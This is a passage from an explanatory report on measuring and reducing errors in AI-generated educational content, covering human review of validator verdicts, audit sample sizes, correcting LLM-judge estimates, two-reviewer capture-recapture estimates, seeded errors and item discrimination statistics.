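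Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read, so they counted some of the same evidence twice. A reviewer who thinks an item looks fine and then sees that a validator passed it could make the second mistake if the same fluent explanation misled both.

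The researchers then calculated the best way to divide the cases for one lung condition between radiologists and the AI, assuming each radiologist's reading cost $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it cost enough, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI's predictions. The researchers based this calculation on the experiment's data and did not test the arrangement in a hospital. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that the result may not apply to generative AI.

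Jain and colleagues tested a similar division of work in fact-checking. The AI alone rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the majority vote of unaided people replaced the AI's ratings on the 280 low-confidence sentences. It reached 91.3% when people were given quotations, though some of that increase may be due to practice, because people from the earlier tests could take part again.

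The weakness of this approach is that no person checks the AI's high-confidence judgments. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that no person judged. A validator's confidence also applies only to the faults it is designed to detect.

### What reviewers lose when the verdict is hidden

The main objection to hiding the validator's verdict is that it is often right, and its warnings help. In another fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 1,501 people 30 statements each, with GPT-4o's estimate of how likely each one was to be true. People classified 73.5% correctly. The researchers predicted that accuracy would fall to 67.3% without the estimates, and in a second experiment people did significantly worse without them.

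These people's main problem was overconfidence in their own knowledge, not automation bias. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Experts can also need a warning. EduPanel's judge flagged a biology error that all 12 experts had accepted.

But most of the benefit came from statements on which the AI was confident. If the AI decided those alone, the predicted accuracy was 75.1% when people saw its estimates for the rest and 74.8% when they didn't. The estimates therefore mattered little on the uncertain statements, where people were most useful. The researchers also estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly better than the AI alone. This applies to facts from Wikipedia, not to whether a lesson suits a class.

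Hiding the word "passed" from reviewers of approved items removes little information, because every item in the queue has that label. The scores, flags and reasons are more useful, and reviewers can still see them after recording their own judgment. In EduPanel's two-round design, experts who had already scored a video rarely moved toward the judge's false scores.

Recording a judgment first doesn't fully solve the problem. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed each case without the AI before seeing its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that this order affected the quality of the diagnoses. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion can still give the AI's prediction the wrong weight.

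A publisher could reduce that risk by revealing only warnings. If a reviewer accepts the fractions question with 3/32 as the answer, a note that a program got 6 gives them something to check in a few seconds. If the reviewer rejects it because of the word "holds", a note that the arithmetic passed is irrelevant but might lead them to drop the objection. A 30-second second look at each of the 160 doubtful items would take 80 minutes, or about six seconds per item averaged over all 760. The publisher should keep both the first and the final decision to see whether the warnings corrected mistakes or introduced new ones.

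## How can a team measure the errors that escape?

Reviewers' saved decisions show only the defects that somebody caught, so they leave out errors that passed every check. To count those errors, a team has to review accepted items again or estimate the number from the defects its reviewers found.

### Why the approval rate doesn't help

To measure a validator's catch rate, the share of defective drafts it rejects, somebody has to read the rejects as well as the approved items. The approval rate isn't enough, because a validator that rejects drafts at random can have the same approval rate as a good one. Reviewing only the approved items isn't enough either, as the VeriMath and Campus AI studies showed. In the running example, 40 of the 760 approved items are defective. If 160 of the 240 rejects are also defective, the validator caught 160 of 200 defective drafts, or 80%. If only 10 are, it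 caught 10 of 50, or 20%, and rejected 230 sound drafts.

The team only needs to audit a sample of each group. Suppose an auditor finds that 40 of 60 rejected items and eight of 150 approved items are defective. Scaling up to the full groups gives about 160 defective rejected items and 41 defective approved items, for a catch rate of about 80%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of defects found in the approved sample. Eight defective items in 150 are consistent with about 21 to 77 among all 760 approved items, which puts the catch rate between 67% and 89%. Uncertainty about the rejected items alone would put it between 76% and 82%.

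### A blind test of a quality gate

Few studies sample both the outputs that automated checks pass and those they fail. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) does, but it concerns a marketing analytics chatbot, so applying it to lessons is an extrapolation. Maiorano took 20 test cases that the automated checks had failed and 40 that they had passed. Two people then accepted or rejected each response without seeing the automated verdict.

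Their judgments hardly matched the gate's. Cohen's kappa was 0.167 for one person and 0.000, no better than chance, for the other. The published agreement rates imply these counts:

| | Rejected, of the 20 that failed the gate | Rejected, of the 40 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 6 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 |

The second person rejected 10% of each group, as though the gate's verdict had nothing to do with the quality of the response.

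Of the 20 responses that failed the gate, 16 were too slow and four had technical faults that a reader couldn't see in the text. An LLM judge accepted 13 of those 20 and rejected nine of the 40 that had passed, for faults such as invented product features and answers that broke off. Maiorano concludes that the gate and the readers cover different kinds of failure. That is reasonable, but it also means that the gate's pass rate is poor evidence about content. A publisher whose validator rejects items mostly for formatting would have the same problem.

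The sample also contains far more gate failures than normal use would. The first person rejected 12 responses, six of which had failed the gate, for an apparent catch rate of 50%. But only about 2% of cases failed in an average test run. If each group is scaled back to its usual size, the gate would have stopped only about 4% of the responses that this person would reject. Sixty cases are too few to trust that figure, but a team needs to make this correction whenever it samples failed items more heavily than passed ones.

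### How many items to audit

To measure the errors that escape, a team has to audit a sample of released items, after human review. An audit of validator-approved items before human review measures what the validator missed. If the reviewer in the running example removes 24 of the 40 defective items and no sound ones, 16 defective items remain among the 736 released, or 2.2%.

An auditor who reads a random sample gets an estimate with a margin of error. The table gives 95% intervals, from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of such samples:

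| Items read | Defects found | Plausible defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 4.0% to 6.2% |
| 446 | 10 | 1.2% to 4.1% |
| 300 | 0 | below about 1% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items. The fourth row matches the factual errors in the 446 Campus AI exercises. In a catalog of 10,000 items, the interval in that row would mean 120 to 410 errors.

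The last row comes from the following calculation. If 1% of items were defective, the chance of finding no defects in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if reviewers find no defects in the sample, the team can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 1%. Reviewing 300 items at two minutes each takes ten hours.

All of this assumes that the auditor catches every defect. An auditor who catches 60% of them and finds none in 300 items has shown only that the defect rate is below about 1.7%.

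A team that routes doubtful items to reviewers also needs a separate sample of the items nobody read. In the running example, the 160 doubtful items contain 30 of the 40 defects (75%), which leaves 10 among the other 600 (1.7%). *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves that, for a given defect rate and share of items reviewed, the share of errors selected for review determines the error rate among the rest. A team therefore shouldn't present the 75% and the 1.7% as separate pieces of evidence.

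### Correcting a judge's own count

An LLM judge can check every draft, but the share it rejects isn't the share that is defective. It misses some defects and rejects some sound drafts. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening in 1978. With *p*, *s* and *f* as before (the generator's defect rate, the validator's catch rate and its rate of false rejections), the judge rejects a share

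*j* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*j* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the running example, the judge rejects 24% of drafts, catches 80% of defective ones and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The corrected defect rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. The formula needs the rejection rate across all drafts, because the judge has rejected none of the approved items. Putting the corrected *p* into the earlier formula for *q* gives a residual defect rate of 5.3%.

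The team still needs people to label some drafts to estimate *s* and *f*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out the uncertainty this adds. By their method, 200 labeled drafts in the running example would give the defect rate to within roughly 6.4 percentage points, even if the judge had read an unlimited number of drafts. But labeling 200 random drafts without the judge would give the rate to within about 5.5 points. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human preferences was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although a judge did so on an easier set.

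The correction is more useful when a team can reuse the same labels for many batches. Suppose a model update doubles the generator's defect rate to 40%, but the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge now rejects 38% of drafts, and the formula correctly gives 40% without any new labels. If the update also makes the defects harder to see, so that *s* falls to 60%, the judge rejects only 30%. A team that still uses the old value of 80% will estimate a defect rate of about 29% instead of 40%.

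That mistake can be large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Correcting with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another. The judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. Fiedler recommends checking *s* − *f* first, because the formula divides by it. If a judge catches 30% of defects and rejects 20% of sound drafts, *s* − *f* is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in *j* shifts the estimate by ten.

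Sometimes the result is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labeled cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) got values above 100% in 30 of 35 cases because the items were easier than the ones used to measure the judge. A smaller mismatch would produce a wrong number that looks reasonable.

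### Two reviewers and the defects both missed

Two people who read the same items separately can estimate how many defects neither of them found. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces the method to the mathematician George Pólya, who suggested it for proofreaders in 1975.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 defects, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the two work independently, the second should also have found about 60% of all the defects, so the total is about 24 / 0.6 = 40. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap (30 × 24 / 18 = 40). Together the reviewers found 36 different defects, so they missed about four.

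The estimate of four missed errors is uncertain. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a version of the formula for small samples, with a margin of error. This version puts the total here between about 34 and 45, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from zero to nine errors. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, found that the usual formulas often underestimate the total.

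The bigger problem is that the two reviewers may not miss defects independently. Suppose there are 40 defects and both reviewers see the validator's verdict and reasons. Because of what they read, neither checks for 20 of the defects, perhaps because a note states that the arithmetic is correct. Of the other 20, one reviewer finds 15, the other finds 12, and nine of these are the same, so together they find 18. The formula estimates a total of 15 × 12 / 9 = 20 defects, which suggests that they missed two when they missed 22.

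If the verdict made both reviewers less attentive at random, they would catch fewer defects, but the estimate would stay about right. The estimate becomes too low when the verdict leads both reviewers to miss the same defects. Hard defects also lower the estimate, even in blind review. With the 30 easy and 10 hard defects from the earlier example, each reviewer finds 24, about 19 of which both find, so the estimated total is about 30 instead of the actual 40.

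Using a second model in place of a second person probably makes this worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three LLM judges assess 84 cases that one automated judge had confidently got wrong. The LLM judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer looks mainly at the mathematics and the other at the wording, because they will find few of the same defects even if they miss very little.

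### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known defect that the team hides among ordinary items to see whether reviewers catch it. Programmers in the 1970s used this method, which they had borrowed from a radar system that kept its operators alert with false signals.

If a reviewer catches 24 of 40 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. If the same reviewer also finds 24 real defects, there were probably about 40, of which 16 escaped. But with only 40 seeds, the catch rate could be from 45% to 74%, so the number of escapes could be from about 9 to 30. The team also has to remove every seeded error before release.

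Seeded errors measure real performance only if they resemble real defects. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI review tools on them. The first set was so basic that the tools caught nearly everything. With a harder set of 100, they caught between 30 and 71. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions, such as a missing statement about which measures the researchers had collected. Both rounds used the same kind of software, so the choice of errors largely determined how good the tools looked. The numbers don't carry over to human reviewers, but the same problem would arise with them.

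*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) likewise found that nearly every system caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters checked 50 contradictions that a language model had written into scientific papers and found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. A reviewer could notice the poor fit without understanding the mistake. In the EduPanel study, Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 planted errors as invalid and kept only those that experts could check from the video. The experts' 44% detection rate may therefore overestimate how often they would catch subtler errors.

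Drafts that the validator rejected are easier to collect as seeds than real defects, but they are likely to be too obvious. Real defects found through audits or student complaints are probably better, although they exclude any kind that nobody has noticed. Adding 40 seeds to the 760 approved items would raise the defect rate from 5.3% to 10%, which might make reviewers more alert than usual. Spreading the seeds over several months would reduce that effect.

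Planted errors don't measure false rejections, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all. In Litvak's test, one model caught 66 planted errors but made 704 comments in all, and Litvak couldn't tell how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. To measure false rejections, a team should also include some items it knows to be sound.

### When experts disagree

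All these methods need someone to decide what counts as a defect. The two people in Maiorano's study agreed on 50 of 60 responses, but their kappa was only 0.359 because they both accepted most of them. One rejected 12 responses and the other rejected six, with four in common. Pólya's formula estimates a total of 12 × 6 / 4 = 18 defects, four more than they found between them. But the formula assumes that every disagreement is a defect one person missed. If one person was stricter, there may be no hidden defects.

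Disagreement between reviewers can greatly change a measured defect rate. In the study by Beauchesne and colleagues, two teachers rated 37 of the exercises and agreed that 26 were good. At least one teacher found fault with the other 11, or 30%, while the defect rate in the whole review was 13.5%. The 37 exercises may not have been typical, but part of the difference probably arose because two people could object instead of one.

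Auditors' mistakes distort the measured defect rate more as content improves. An auditor who wrongly objects to 2% of sound items will report a defect rate of about 2% in a perfect collection. A low measured rate may therefore consist mostly of the auditor's mistakes, and a larger sample won't fix this. A third expert can settle disputes about whether an answer is right by checking a source. But disputes about whether an explanation is clear enough may have no correct verdict, so it makes sense to report factual errors separately from matters of judgment.

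### What learners' answers add

Students' answers provide evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. On a sound question, stronger students should do better than weaker ones. *Discrimination* measures how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A negative value means stronger students do worse, which a wrong answer key could cause.

Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, tested 45 students with 22 questions that GPT-4o had written for a university course on language processing. The abstract reports "strong discrimination" and the text gives an average discrimination of 0.75, but the values in the paper's table average about −0.13. Five questions provide no information about discrimination because every student gave the same answer, and ten of the other 17 have negative values.

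Ten wrong keys out of 17 would be surprising, since three experts had checked the test, and the result may have another explanation. The students also rated each question from one to five stars, and the researchers used a single trait to explain both the answers and the ratings. That trait may partly reflect how generously a student rates questions. The sample was also smaller than the usual guideline of about 500 test takers for this kind of analysis. The ratings themselves may be more useful. Students gave the questions an average of 3.8 stars and experts gave them 4.5, so the students may have noticed problems that the experts missed.

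In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), 1,208 students in 71 college classes took AI-written exams. On average, the questions discriminated about as well as those from an Advanced Placement practice exam. But the statistical model allowed only positive discrimination values, so a wrong answer key could not produce a negative one. The model also pooled information across questions, because each class averaged only about 17 students and most courses had their own exam. Pooling makes sense for judging AI-written questions in general, but it can hide a single bad question.

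A simpler check is to look at which option the strongest students chose when they were marked wrong on a question. If most of them picked the same one, a teacher should solve the problem again. With 17 students, that may mean four or five people, which is enough reason to reread the question but too few to estimate how many answer keys are wrong.
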